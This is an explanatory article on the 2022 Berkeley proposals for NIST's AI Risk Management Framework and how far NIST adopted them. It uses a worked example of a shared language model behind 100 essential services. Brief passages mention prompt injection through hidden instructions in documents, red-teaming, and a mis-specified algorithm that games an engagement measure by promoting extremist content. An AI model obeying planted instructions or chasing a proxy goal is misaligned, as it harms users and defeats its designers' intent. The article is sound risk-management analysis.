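# "Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management": the 2022 Berkeley proposals for NIST's AI framework

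## The NIST framework and why the paper was written

The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is a voluntary guide to finding, assessing and reducing the risks of artificial intelligence. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US Department of Commerce's agency for measurement and technical standards, published version 1.0 in January 2023. While NIST was drafting it, four researchers at the University of California, Berkeley wrote text the agency could add so that the framework would also cover very rare events that could harm society as a whole. *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2022) contains that text, the reasons for it, and a list of further topics for NIST to take up later.

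### A voluntary framework and its parts

Congress directed NIST to write the framework, and NIST (2021) also presented it as part of its response to an executive order on American leadership in AI. Its use is voluntary, and NIST does not inspect or fine organisations that ignore it. Such a framework provides a shared vocabulary and a set of results to aim for, and organisations decide how to reach them. NIST promised a "catalog of outcomes" instead of uniform requirements in its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), an early outline for public comment.

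The catalogue has four parts, which NIST calls functions. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the central chapter of version 1.0, describes them:

- Govern concerns the organisation itself: its policies, its training, who answers for decisions, and how much risk its leaders will accept.
- Map concerns one AI system in its setting: what it is for, who will use it, what could go wrong and for whom. By the end of this work the organisation should know enough for a first decision on whether to build or deploy the system at all.
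- Measure covers testing the system and tracking the risks that came up under Map.
- Manage covers the response, which may mean avoiding a risk, reducing it, sharing it, transferring it (to an insurer, say) or accepting it.

Each function is divided into categories, and each category into numbered subcategories. Map, for example, has five categories and 18 subcategories. A subcategory describes, in a sentence or two, something that should be true of a well-run organisation. Under Map 5.1, the organisation has identified and documented the likelihood and size of each impact of its system, using evidence such as past uses of similar systems and public incident reports. The subcategory doesn't specify a method, a threshold or which impacts to consider, so a bank checking a loan model and a laboratory training a large language model could both meet it with very different amounts of work.

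More detail is in NIST's Playbook, an online companion to the framework that suggests concrete actions for each subcategory. Profiles adapt the framework to a particular sector, technology or use and show which outcomes matter most there. All of this is optional too. Organisations may apply every subcategory or only a few, and NIST warns against treating the actions as a checklist. A company could therefore use the AI RMF in good faith and never consider whether its system might contribute to a disaster, unless the guidance it followed covered that risk.

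### Why rare disasters drop out of view

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), another chapter of version 1.0, defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences. NIST does not say how to combine them, but the simplest way is to multiply them, which gives an expected loss.

Suppose a company runs an AI system that can fail in two ways. An ordinary failure has a 50% chance of happening in any year and would cost $2 million. A disastrous failure has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost society $50 billion. The expected loss is $1 million a year from the ordinary failure and $5 million a year from the disastrous one, so by this measure the disastrous failure is the larger risk.

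In ten years, though, the company should expect about five ordinary failures, and it has a 99.9% chance of avoiding the disaster. Staff who rank risks by past incidents will put the disaster last or leave it out. The company also has a financial reason to give it less weight. If the firm is worth $1 billion, it cannot lose more than that and other people bear the rest, so its own expected loss from the disaster is at most $100,000 a year, a tenth of its expected loss from the ordinary failure.

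If 1,000 companies each run such a system and the failures are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5% a year, and about 63% over ten years. Nearly all of these companies could truthfully report a clean record over that decade.

In practice nobody would know that the figure was 1 in 10,000 rather than 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, which makes the risk even easier to set aside. NIST cautions that an organisation's inability to measure a risk does not mean the risk is high or low. NIST also does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable, and leaves that to organisations, industries and lawmakers.

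### How the framework and the paper developed

NIST sought public input as it wrote the framework. It asked for information, published an outline and then two full drafts, and took written comments and held workshops along the way. The Berkeley researchers took part from the start. Most of the agency's dates below come from NIST's *AI RMF Development* (2021).

| Date | NIST | Berkeley researchers |
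|---|---|---|
| 29 July 2021 | Request for information | |
| September 2021 | Responses due on the 15th | First submission |
| 13 December 2021 | Concept paper | |
| January 2022 | Comments due on the 25th | Second submission |
| 17 March 2022 | Initial draft | |
| 28 April 2022 | | Comments on the initial draft |
| 17 May 2022 | | Working paper posted online |
| June 2022 | | First version on arXiv, a preprint server |
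| 18 August 2022 | Second draft | |
| 7 September 2022 | | Revised version |
| 26 January 2023 | Version 1.0, with a Playbook open for comment | |
| 23 February 2023 | | Last revision |
| 30 March 2023 | First complete Playbook | |

Any claim about the paper's influence depends on the order of publication. The working paper came out about three weeks after comments on the initial draft had closed, and three months before the second draft. The last revision came out four weeks after version 1.0, so a resemblance between the two could just as well mean that the authors had adjusted their text to NIST's. Only the 2022 versions and the group's letters can be evidence of influence on version 1.0. The last revision could still have influenced the Playbook, because NIST was accepting comments for its spring update through the end of February.

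### The gap the authors saw

NIST had already raised the problem of rare disasters in its concept paper, before the Berkeley paper was written. It gave the evaluation of effects that are "long-term, low probability, systemic, and high impact" as an example of AI's unusual challenges. It also said that anyone tackling catastrophic risks to society should consider the combined danger from unlikely but very damaging effects of AI, and should consider how to keep "ever more powerful advanced AI systems" aligned, meaning that their behaviour matches what their designers intend.

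This was notable language for a government standards agency in 2021. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, singled the passage out for strong support in its *FLI Response to NIST Concept Paper* (2022). The Berkeley researchers had raised the subject earlier, in their response to NIST's request for information. According to *NIST’s AI risk management framework should address key societal-scale risks*, a notice from the University of California research institute CITRIS, that response covered risks to democracy and security, risks to human rights and well-being, and global catastrophes. NIST wrote that the concept paper drew on responses to the request, but it credited nobody in particular for the passage.

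Three months later, the initial draft had no clear counterpart to the passage. In *Response to NIST AI RMF Initial Draft*, Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022) pointed this out and recommended that NIST adapt or restore the passage. They acknowledged that the draft mentioned large-scale harm to the financial system or global supply chains, and risks that might grow as AI systems evolve, but they wanted a clearer discussion of catastrophe.

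They gave several reasons in their letter. Large language models such as GPT-3 and PaLM could serve as the base for many applications, so one weakness might appear in several high-stakes fields at once. Addressing a risk early also takes fewer resources than addressing it late. Finally, NIST already had a precedent in its own guidance. Its Cybersecurity Framework refers users to a catalogue of security controls, which refers them to a guide on risk assessment, and that guide's rating scale includes a "catastrophic adverse effect" on individuals, organisations or society.

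Two smaller comments in the letter concerned how NIST thought about risk. NIST had described the framework as responsive to new risks as they emerge. Barrett and colleagues replied that adapting is often sensible under uncertainty but is not enough for a known hazard whose effects would be irreversible. They also corrected a sentence in which NIST said that some risks may have a low probability in the short term but "a high likelihood for adverse impacts". This wording confused the likelihood of an event with the size of its impact, which are separate quantities in NIST's own definition of risk. They proposed "could cause very high adverse impacts if they occur" instead.

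But restoring a paragraph would only have brought back a general statement. NIST had said in its concept paper that it wanted "actionable guidance", meaning text that tells an organisation what to do. By April 2022 it had not yet released the companion guide that would contain the practical detail. Barrett and colleagues judged that NIST had limited resources for writing such guidance on catastrophic risks, so they drafted it themselves in a form that NIST could incorporate with little extra work.

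### The authors and their case for voluntary text

Anthony Barrett, the lead author, was a visiting scholar in the AI Security Initiative at Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (CLTC). By 2023 he was also a senior policy analyst at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, an organisation that supports research on risks to human survival (Barrett 2023, *Future Proof?*). Jessica Newman directed the AI Security Initiative, Dan Hendrycks was a doctoral candidate at the Berkeley AI Research Lab, and Brandie Nonnecke directed the CITRIS Policy Lab. Funding came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with a programme on catastrophic risks from AI. The authors came to NIST's process with an established interest in extreme risks, which they stated openly. That interest is a reason to look at what their proposals would require of a developer as well as at how serious the danger sounds.

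Companies are free to ignore the AI RMF, but Barrett and colleagues argued that it was still worth the work because it could serve as soft law, meaning norms that are not legally binding but that people have reasons to follow. A court deciding whether a developer took due care needs a standard of reasonable conduct, and published guidance from a federal agency is an obvious candidate. An insurer deciding whether to cover a high-stakes system has a similar need. If courts and insurers may ask about the AI RMF, developers have an incentive to follow it before they are required to. Legislators can later make parts of it binding, for instance by requiring one industry to comply with a given standard. Barrett and colleagues based their argument on NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which companies can already use to help show that they took due care.

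The argument is plausible, but the analogy is weaker for catastrophes than for ordinary AI failures. Security breaches happen constantly, so insurers have claims to learn from and courts have cases to decide, but a catastrophe that has never happened provides neither. The threat of a lawsuit also stops growing with the harm once the damages exceed what a company can pay. NIST wrote that using the AI RMF alone will not change an organisation's culture or "provide the appropriate incentives". The route through legislation does not depend on a stream of past cases, and for catastrophic risks it looks like the stronger part of the argument.

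### How the authors chose what to propose

Barrett and colleagues did not offer NIST everything they thought important. To go forward for version 1.0, a piece of guidance had to pass a set of tests:

- It had to be actionable, so that a developer or user of AI could carry it out.
- It had to fit with enterprise risk management, the process by which a company handles all its risks together, and with existing standards.
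- An organisation had to be able to document what it had done, even where it could not measure the risk.
- It had to be modular, so that NIST or a user could adopt one piece without the others.
- It had to stay usable for about ten years.

The authors put topics that did not qualify on a roadmap for later versions of the framework or for separate publications. They considered these topics critical but thought that good guidance on them would take longer to write. Four pieces of guidance did qualify, covering misuse, catastrophic-risk factors, human rights and reporting.

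Because the documentation test requires a written record instead of a number, it can cover risks that nobody can yet quantify. If the guidance had required a credible probability for each harm, almost nothing about catastrophes would have qualified, for the same reason the 1 in 10,000 figure above failed. But it is much easier for a reviewer to check that a company wrote something about a catastrophic risk than to check whether the company thought hard about it, and a careless analysis may produce the same paperwork as a careful one.

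The ten-year test conflicts with the first one. In a field moving this fast, text stays usable for a decade mostly by being general, which makes it harder to act on. The methods that a developer of the most advanced systems would want, such as ways to measure how well a model's behaviour matches its designers' goals, were the least settled in 2022 and ended up on the roadmap. Ten years now seems optimistic, because NIST is revising version 1.0 less than four years after releasing it.

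Barrett and colleagues tested the draft mostly by asking people to read it. *Actionable-guidance and roadmap recommendations for the NIST AI Risk Management Framework* (Dan H and Barrett, 2022) shared the working paper on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Barrett and colleagues invited comments by email or online form, especially from people who already worked on catastrophic risks. An appendix to the paper listed questions for reviewers, and the paper thanked reviewers by name. Such readers are well placed to notice a missing danger, but less likely to know whether a product team with a deadline or a compliance officer new to the subject could follow the instructions and reach a sensible answer. Barrett and colleagues discussed user testing but reported no results from any, so the claim that the guidance was actionable rested on their own judgement and that of their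 reviewers.

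## The guidance proposed for the framework's first version

A developer following the four proposals that passed the authors' tests would list what people might do with its system, assess the harm to society that could follow, check the effects on human rights, and share its findings. Barrett and colleagues put these tasks in roughly the order a development team would need them. In the last revision, they matched each instruction to subcategories of the AI RMF, most often Map 5.1 and Map 1.1, which covers a system's purposes, users and setting.

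The instructions are general, so an invented example helps show what a company following them would do. Suppose a developer sells a language model that 100 essential services build on, including ambulance dispatch centres, hospital booking desks and benefits offices. Each service fails on 1% of days.

If the failures are independent, ten or more services fail on the same day about once in 36,000 years. If every failure instead comes from a fault in the shared model, all 100 services fail together on one day in 100, or three or four times a year, and none fail on the other days. In both cases the average is one failure a day and each service fails on 1% of days, so dispatchers who saw only their own logs could not tell which situation they were in.

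A real case would probably lie somewhere in between. Even if the shared model caused only a tenth of each service's failures, all 100 services would fail together on 1 day in 1,000, or about once every three years.

### Listing uses and misuses

In addition to a system's intended use, Barrett and colleagues ask developers to list other beneficial uses and misuse cases. Staff can find other beneficial uses, including those that customers might try on their own initiative, by brainstorming, reading about similar systems and looking at competitors' products. Misuse cases are ways an attacker or an ordinary user could misuse the system, on purpose or by accident.

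The concept of a misuse case comes from computer security. Considering malice and accident together saves work because one safeguard often handles both. For example, a program that accepts only inputs of an expected form will block both a hostile command and a typing error. To find misuse cases, staff can consult public catalogues of attacks on AI systems or set up a red team, a group that attacks the system to find its weaknesses. They record whether each case is a way to attack the system or a way to use it to attack something else.

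Product, operations, user experience, policy and ethics staff work on both lists, with security staff added for the misuses and marketing and sales staff for the beneficial uses. The company should look for other uses during planning and design at the latest, and for misuses at every stage until it retires the system. It should revisit the lists at planned milestones or once a year, whichever comes first. Employees and outsiders need a protected way to report misuse.

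The company then uses these lists in later decisions. A plausible new use may need its own risk assessment, because a product that looks harmless can end up in a sensitive setting. The company adds misuse cases to its risk register, its running list of known risks. It can also forbid some uses and tell its customers. OpenAI did roughly this. When it announced GPT-2 in 2019, it published categories of possible misuse, and these apparently informed its later rules on what customers could build with GPT-3.

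If the developer in the example designed its model to draft letters, a search for other uses would turn up the ambulance dispatchers. The misuse list might include an attacker who hides instructions in a document that the model reads, a fraudster who uses the model to imitate a benefits office, and a tired clerk who treats a draft as a checked answer. None of these entries describes 100 services failing at once. Barrett and colleagues expected the lists to help identify sectors exposed to correlated failure, but someone would have to compare the entries and notice that they all depend on the same model.

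### Bringing catastrophe into the risk assessment

In their proposal on catastrophic-risk factors, Barrett and colleagues widen the ordinary risk assessment to cover harm to other organisations, individuals, groups and society, as well as to the company itself. Harm to society includes damage to critical infrastructure, economic and national security, democratic institutions and the environment. They took much of this list from earlier NIST publications, and their instructions on choosing scenarios were the bigger change.

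The guidance tells staff not to consider only the most likely scenarios and not to ignore "Black Swan" events, meaning novel or extreme ones. They also should not ignore a scenario because they cannot yet measure its probability or consequences, especially if it could be severe. They can enter it in the risk register without a number and track it.

These instructions address a problem that the law professor Kaminski (2023) describes in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. Risk regulation works best on harms that people can quantify, and it can obscure other harms. One of her sources notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused to consider terrorist attacks because nobody could quantify the risk. An instruction to record unmeasurable scenarios would help in a case like that, where people can picture the event but cannot quantify its risk. It does much less for events that nobody has imagined,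 which is what "Black Swan" often means. Barrett and colleagues also ask companies to assess "reasonably foreseeable" impacts, and it is hard to see how an event could be both reasonably foreseeable and a complete surprise. The workable reading is that staff should search harder for extreme scenarios and record the ones they find.

Barrett and colleagues recommend that companies assess risks at each stage of a system's life and reassess them at milestones or at least once a year. For high-stakes or very capable systems, they suggest asking whether any answer would change if staff looked beyond the next year. Some harms appear only after long use, and others grow over time. The 100 services, for example, might keep their manual procedures for the first year but lose the staff who remember them by the fifth, when the same fault would do far more damage.

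A company should also decide in advance which events would make it reassess before the next scheduled review. The paper's two examples are a safeguard that doesn't work as expected and an advance in AI, such as much more powerful systems or cloud computing, that arrives earlier than expected. The developer in the example might decide to reassess if its backup model fails in a drill, or when the hundredth essential service signs up.

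Barrett and colleagues argue that this work also benefits the company, since causing large harm to society can damage its reputation, reduce its sales and expose it to legal liability. The legal scholar Kolt (2024) takes nearly the opposite view: organisations that build AI do not suffer the consequences of diffuse harms to society, so they have little incentive to install adequate safeguards. Each view fits some harms better than others. Journalists will quickly name the developer if 100 services fail on one morning, but perhaps nobody will trace thousands of slightly unfair decisions across the country to its model. The business argument is therefore weakest for slow, scattered harms, which Barrett and colleagues also wanted companies to assess.

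### The impact scale and the added factors

To rate how bad a scenario would be, Barrett and colleagues borrowed a five-level scale from NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments*, the 2012 cybersecurity manual they had cited to NIST as a precedent. They left out the range of scores that the manual gives for each level.

| Impact | Expected effect | What it could look like | NIST's score |
|---|---|---|---|
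| Very high | Multiple severe or catastrophic effects | Several effects of the kind in the next row | 96–100 |
| High | A severe or catastrophic effect | The organisation cannot perform a primary function; major damage or financial loss; death or life-threatening injury | 80–95 |
| Moderate | A serious effect | Primary functions continue but work much less well; significant damage, loss or injury, with no threat to life | 21–79 |
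| Low | A limited effect | Primary functions work noticeably less well; minor damage, loss or harm | 5–20 |
| Very low | A negligible effect | | 0–4 |

They made only two changes of substance to the text. Where NIST had listed effects on an organisation, on individuals, on other organisations or on "the Nation", they wrote "the Nation or society as a whole", to match the scope of the AI RMF. And under "High" they added a list of factors that could lead to severe or catastrophic consequences for society:

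- Correlated failures across high-stakes fields, such as critical infrastructure or essential services. The 100 services are a case of this.
- Other systemic impacts that accumulate, accrue, correlate or compound across society. Many small harms may add up to a large one, or a risk that is slight in any one month may become considerable over several years. The authors include correlated bias here. If a model misunderstands speakers of one dialect, the dispatcher, the hospital and the benefits office all misunderstand them.
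- Many high-impact uses or misuses beyond the original purpose, as with large language models and other general-purpose AI. This entry also covers recursive improvement, in which a system helps to improve the most advanced AI, for instance by writing code or searching for better designs.
- Mis-specified goals, where a system pursues a simple or short-term measure in place of what its designers want. A social media algorithm that maximises engagement may learn to show people extremist content.

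In the example, the factors improve the assessment before the team rates any risks. A team that assessed the services one at a time could enter 100 separate failures in its register and give each a modest rating. The entry on correlated failures prompts the team to add another event, in which all 100 fail on the same day, and to rate it separately.

### What the ratings hide

The scale is much less useful for comparing the worst scenarios with each other. A fault that kills one person and a national disaster both fit the description of "High" impact, because both involve loss of life. "Very high" does not reliably separate them, since it depends on the number of severe effects, not their size. A fault that kills one patient and bankrupts one clinic has two severe effects, so a literal reader could rate it above a disaster that the register describes as a single effect. NIST's scores don't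 help much either, because everything from one death to the collapse of a country has to fit between 80 and 100.

The added factors do not fix this, because they describe how harm could happen, not how large it would be. "Potential for correlated robustness failures" applies to 100 ambulance services, and to 100 library catalogues if a town counts its library as essential. Every large general-purpose model meets at least one factor because it has many possible uses, whether or not it is likely to hurt anyone. The list works well for choosing which systems need a closer look, and Barrett and colleagues suggested that companies could adapt their guidance for that purpose. But a company with ten such systems could not use the list to decide which to deal with first.

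Barrett and colleagues did not adapt the separate tables in NIST's guide for combining impact with likelihood. Under those tables, an accident that a company expects less than once in ten years is at most a "Moderate" risk if its impact is "Very high", and at most a "Low" risk if its impact is "High", even when harm is almost certain once the accident happens. The tables also treat a yearly chance of 1 in 20 the same as 1 in 10,000. A company could therefore follow the instruction not to ignore an unlikely catastrophe, enter it in the register, and then rank it below a fault that does moderate damage every week. NIST presents its tables as a starting point that organisations can adjust, and a company that takes the proposal seriously would have to adjust these.

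Barrett and colleagues' guidance lets any company replace the rating scale with quantitative estimates where possible, for example of health and safety risks. For the most capable general-purpose systems, they suggested that developers, after rating each impact, also consider estimating potential deaths or lost quality-adjusted life years, a measure that combines length of life with health. They wanted developers to see which scenarios could be orders of magnitude worse than others.

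Suppose that when one service fails alone, its neighbours take over most of the work and 0.1 people die on average. When all 100 fail, none can take over and 500 people die. The same number of service failures would then kill about 37 people a year if the failures were independent, and about 1,800 if they were perfectly correlated. The scale rates both events "High" because both can kill, although the estimated annual deaths differ fiftyfold.

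Those death figures are invented, and a real developer would struggle to find better ones. Barrett and colleagues acknowledged that estimates for rare or novel events have serious limitations. A number can also look scientific when it is really a policy decision. Kaminski gives the example of food regulators who had to apply animal studies of carcinogens to people and settled on a conversion factor of 100. A developer estimating deaths would have to make similar choices, such as how long to assume an outage lasts. Even so, if the developer writes down the assumptions behind a rough estimate, a reviewer can dispute them, which isn't possible with a rating of "High" alone.

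### Checking the effects on human rights

The human rights proposal starts with the people a system could harm. Barrett and colleagues based it on the United Nations' Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948, which lists the rights, and its Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights of 2011, which set out what companies should do to respect them. They saw two advantages. Companies can draw on decades of work by negotiators and courts to define terms such as privacy and non-discrimination, instead of inventing their own definitions. Protecting rights also overlaps with preventing disasters, because catastrophes often hurt disadvantaged people most.

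The company considers how its system could affect the rights in each relevant article. Article 2 covers discrimination, Article 3 life and personal security, and Article 12 privacy. Under other articles, the company considers effects on expression, assembly, political participation, and work, including whether the system could displace workers and lower their standard of living. It starts as early as possible and repeats the review at regular intervals. When it finds a problem, it acts to prevent or reduce the harm, checks whether this worked, gives people a way to complain and obtain a remedy, and communicates severe risks. It should treat the risk of contributing to gross abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever it operates.

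A review of the 100 services under Article 3, on the right to life, would immediately identify the ambulances as a concern. Under Article 2, on discrimination, it might find that the model has trouble with a dialect, and under Article 25, on an adequate standard of living, that the model wrongly marks some benefits claims as incomplete. Claimants could then be allowed to appeal to a person who does not rely on the model.

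That remedy fills a gap in the rest of the guidance. Kaminski points out that risk regulation often does nothing for people after they have been harmed, and that without their claims regulators lose a source of information about what is going wrong. A company's internal complaints procedure is weaker than a court, but it can provide some redress and some of that information.

### Reporting without helping attackers

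Under the last proposal, the developer reports what it has learned about risks, no later than deployment. Barrett and colleagues suggest that information about risks to the company's own operations, reputation and assets go mainly to people inside it. Information about risks to other organisations, individuals, groups and society, including the catastrophic-risk factors, goes to people inside and outside the company. A developer that does not understand a risk can still report that the risk needs more research.

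Misuse is harder to report because a full description could serve as instructions. "Actionable Guidance" recommends describing misuse cases as a whole and leaving out any non-obvious details that an attacker could use. After an incident, the company should report as much as it can under the headings used by the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. The headings include what happened and the type and severity of the harm.

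The developer in the example would tell all 100 services that they depend on one model, that it could fail everywhere at once, and that they should keep a manual fallback. The developer would also warn them that hidden instructions in documents can mislead the model, without publishing wording that does so. Each service sees the same 1% failure rate whether or not the failures are correlated, so the developer's report may be the only way for a hospital to learn that the ambulance service it counts on will be down on the same day.

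However, Barrett and colleagues qualify most of these instructions with "as appropriate" and set no deadline for reporting an incident, so much depends on the developer's goodwill. A company that feared losing customers could decide that a vague warning was appropriate.

### Whose expertise counts

Under all four proposals, the company assesses itself. Researchers object to this approach to AI risk management in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They argue that, on its current path, AI risk management will produce technocratic practices that suit large technology companies' workflows and their mostly technical experts but do not reduce harm enough. They also argue that companies lack independence, do not represent the people at risk, and have routines that can filter out the risk information regulators want them to find. The researchers want companies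 to enlist outsiders with relevant expertise, start from real-world harms, and work back to their causes.

They illustrate the last point with Hurricane Katrina. After the flood, authorities built a $14.5 billion flood control system, but depleted public services and other crumbling infrastructure had also contributed to nearly 1,400 deaths. By analogy, a developer could halve its model's failure rate while the 100 services dismissed the last people who knew how to work without it.

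Much of this criticism applies to the Berkeley guidance. It was meant to fit the way companies already manage risk, and nearly everyone on its staffing list for finding misuses is an employee. People outside the company are optional, so the developer could complete its lists without talking to a dispatcher or a patient. The factor on correlated failures is an exception, since it directs attention to how services depend on each other and not only to the model. The essay also mentions a practical defence of relying on companies, which other scholars see as the only realistic strategy because companies have far more expertise and money than regulators.

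The human rights proposal partly answers the objection, because it begins with harm to people and gives them a way to complain. The essay also favours a form of human rights due diligence, but one in which a whole network of suppliers, developers, users and affected communities works out together where to act. Barrett and colleagues address one company at a time. They cite the UN principle that calls for consulting affected groups, but do not make consultation one of their own instructions. The developer, the hospital and the ambulance service could each complete a careful human rights assessment without having to plan for all three failing at once.

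## What NIST adopted and what it left out

In August 2022, NIST released the second draft of the AI RMF and a draft Playbook that listed the Berkeley paper as an informative reference, an outside document that could help organisations carry out a subcategory. On 28 September the paper's four authors and Mark Nitzberg of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied with 20 pages of comments on both drafts, UC Berkeley's *Response to NIST AI RMF 2nd Draft and Initial Playbook* (2022). Their requests ranged from edits of a word or two to copying whole pages of the paper into the Playbook.

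| What the group asked for | August 2022 drafts | Version 1.0 or current Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the instruction to stop where catastrophic risks are present | "should cease in a safe manner" | Same phrase, with changes around it |
| Add other beneficial uses to Map 1.1 | "Intended purpose" | "Intended purposes, potentially beneficial uses" |
| Add misuse cases to Map 1.1 or Map 5.1 | No mention | No mention |
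| Measure all identified risks (Measure 1.1) | "the most significant risks" | All risks listed under Map, "starting with the most significant" |
| Plan responses to all identified risks (Manage 1.3) | "the most significant risks" | Risks "deemed high priority" |
| Show safety before deployment | "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" | "The AI system to be deployed is demonstrated to be safe" |
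| Write "likelihood and magnitude" in three places in the Playbook | "Likelihood" | Both words in one of the three places |
| Copy the paper's guidance into the Playbook's Map pages | Absent | Absent |

### The instruction to stop

In its first full draft, *AI Risk Management Framework: Initial Draft* (2022), NIST wrote that some risks might be unacceptable, and that the question would then be whether to design, develop or deploy the system at all, but it did not tell anyone to stop building a dangerous system.

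NIST answered that question five months later in its *AI Risk Management Framework: Second Draft* (2022). The draft said that development and deployment "should cease in a safe manner" in some cases where a system presents the highest risk, namely when negative impacts are imminent, severe harms are already occurring, or "catastrophic risks are present". The Berkeley group's September letter asked NIST to keep this sentence, which was already in the draft.

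NIST kept it but changed two other parts of the sentence. It replaced "the highest risk" with "unacceptable negative risk levels". The old wording was relative, and every company has a riskiest system, even if that system poses little risk. The new wording makes more sense, but it depends on a limit that NIST leaves each organisation to set. NIST partly made up for this by naming catastrophic risk as an example of an unacceptable level.

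The other change was from risks that a company has sufficiently "mitigated" to risks it has sufficiently "managed". Mitigating a risk means reducing it, but managing one can also mean accepting it, which NIST lists as a possible response in Manage 1.3. A company could therefore argue that it had managed a catastrophic risk once its board had accepted the risk. That reading would defeat the purpose of the sentence, but the second draft's wording made it harder to defend.

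NIST also didn't explain when a catastrophic risk is "present". If a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster counts, the instruction could stop a great deal of development. If the disaster has to be close at hand, the condition adds little to the one about imminent harm. The instruction appears in the introductory chapter on risk, and none of the numbered subcategories repeats it. Manage 1.1 calls for a decision on whether development or deployment should proceed, but a company that used only the subcategories would not learn that catastrophic risk is a reason not to proceed.

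NIST also weakened its language on rare disasters. The concept paper had called long-term, low-probability, systemic and high-impact effects an unusual challenge of AI, in a passage the group wanted restored. The second draft brought back those four terms but paired each with its opposite, such as long-term with short-term, and described this range of effects as something AI shares with other technologies. NIST kept nearly the same list in version 1.0, as its *Executive Summary* (2023) shows.

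The group had also proposed correcting the sentence in the initial draft that confused likelihood with impact. NIST instead deleted the sentence, removing both the error and a rare mention of risks that are unlikely in the short term.

### Which risks need a response

In the initial draft, NIST called for responses to "enumerated risks", meaning every risk on the organisation's list. It narrowed this to the most significant risks in the second draft, and the UC Berkeley group objected. They argued that an organisation may reasonably decide to monitor or accept a smaller risk, but that it should make that decision rather than ignore the risk. They added that several smaller risks may also be cheap to reduce.

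NIST partly adopted the Berkeley proposals. Under Measure 1.1 in version 1.0 of the framework, an organisation chooses ways to measure all the risks it listed under Map, starting with the most significant. Under Manage 1.3, it plans responses only to the risks it considers high priority.

The group's argument was about smaller risks, but NIST's narrower wording also matters for unlikely disasters. Under Manage 1.2, organisations set priorities by impact, likelihood and the resources or methods available. A very rare disaster would be rated "Moderate" at most under the unmodified tables in NIST's 2012 guide, so a company could record it, leave it off the high-priority list and never plan a response. Under the group's wording, the company would at least have had to document that it accepted the risk and get someone to approve that decision.

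Two additions in version 1.0 help with risks of this kind, although the group did not ask for either in its September letter. NIST had told organisations to document the risks they "will not" measure, then expanded this to risks they "will not – or cannot –" measure. It also added Manage 2.3, on responding to a previously unknown risk once someone identifies it. Both fit the paper's argument that a company should track what it cannot quantify. But any experienced risk manager could have suggested them, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the paper was the source.

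### The closest matches

The clearest sign that NIST used the letter is a minor change in wording. NIST had written that organisations "will want to identify and track emergent risks". The group thought this might not be accurate and suggested that organisations' "risk management efforts will be enhanced by identifying and tracking emergent risks". NIST used those words in version 1.0. It is unlikely to have arrived at the same phrase independently, although another commenter could have suggested it.

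The change to the safety subcategory was more useful. "Deployed product is demonstrated to be safe" could mean that a company may release a product before testing it. The group proposed "The product to be deployed", and NIST wrote "The AI system to be deployed". NIST also made this correction to the subcategory on validity and reliability, though the group had not asked for it there. NIST had already said elsewhere in the second draft that organisations should test systems before deployment, so the edit removed an ambiguity without creating a new duty.

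The group also objected to the singular in phrases such as "intended purpose". General-purpose models such as GPT-3 have many uses, and a company that assesses only one use may miss opportunities and dangers. NIST changed "purpose" to "purposes" in Map 1.1 and Manage 1.1, and added potentially beneficial uses to Map 1.1.

The group had asked NIST to include beneficial uses and misuse cases together, but NIST put only beneficial uses in the subcategory, Map 1.1. NIST did add, in its introduction to Map, that a broad range of perspectives can help organisations anticipate risks from use "beyond intended use". The group had also suggested "use (or abuse/misuse)" for a sentence on security, and a copy of NIST's security guidance on myctrl.tools, a third-party website, has "use (or abuse or misuse)". A security specialist would therefore find the idea, but a product team filling in Map 1.1 could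 describe every helpful use of its model and still leave out misuse such as fraud.

### A citation in the Playbook

NIST's Playbook still cites the paper, as one of five references under Map 5.1 on its *Map* page. The draft Playbook had cited it under Map 5.2, which then covered the likelihood and magnitude of impacts. NIST moved that outcome to Map 5.1 in version 1.0, and the citation moved with it. The group had asked for citations under Map 1.1 and the old Map 5.1, which covered identifying impacts. The paper is now listed under Map 5.1 because of the renumbering, and Map 1.1 does not cite it.

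Being listed as an informative reference is modest recognition. To consider a resource, NIST required at least that it be publicly available online and, if it came from a company, free. The listing shows that NIST's staff found the paper relevant, but a company can follow the Playbook's suggestions without reading any of the references.

Besides a title, the group offered NIST several pages of ready-to-use text in its letter, covering misuse cases, types of harm to society, catastrophic-risk factors and human rights. None of that text appears under Map 1.1 or Map 5.1 today. The group also wanted developers to ask what harmful behaviour a system's objectives might reward, but Map 1.1 doesn't include that question.

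NIST suggests that organisations design their own scale for rating impacts, and offers red, amber and green as an example. Those three colours are no better than the paper's five levels at separating the worst outcomes, but the paper also lists factors that would prompt a company to look for failures that spread across society.

Some of NIST's suggestions come close to the paper's concerns, though the wording differs. The Playbook suggests that developers document whether other AI systems depend on theirs, and any connections to critical infrastructure that could harm outsiders. It also suggests that they check for unplanned capabilities and then revisit earlier steps. The developer whose model supports 100 essential services would probably write down some of those connections, but the Playbook does not suggest assessing what would happen if all the services failed on the same day.

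The omission of "and magnitude" bears most directly on rare disasters. NIST's explanation of Map 5.1 says that organisations may use "likelihood estimates" to decide whether to deploy a system. It mentions magnitude only in the next sentence, which covers how many testing resources to assign once they decide to go ahead. Someone following this literally would worry about a failure with a 50% chance of costing $2 million and approve a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of costing $50 billion. The subcategory itself covers both quantities, so the omission is probably careless drafting rather than policy. The group pointed it out in September 2022, but two of the three places still lack the words.

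In the last revision of their paper, in February 2023, Barrett and colleagues concluded that NIST had addressed catastrophic risk more as a challenge for risk management than through detailed guidance. The texts support this. NIST's instruction to stop is strong, but NIST did not explain how a company would tell whether it applies.

### How much was the group's doing

NIST's final wording matches the group's so closely in a few places that the letter very probably led to those edits. The larger changes are harder to attribute. The instruction to stop first appeared in August 2022, after the group had commented on the initial draft and posted its working paper, so the group could have influenced it. But NIST had itself raised catastrophic risk in December 2021, before the paper existed, and others were pressing the same concern.

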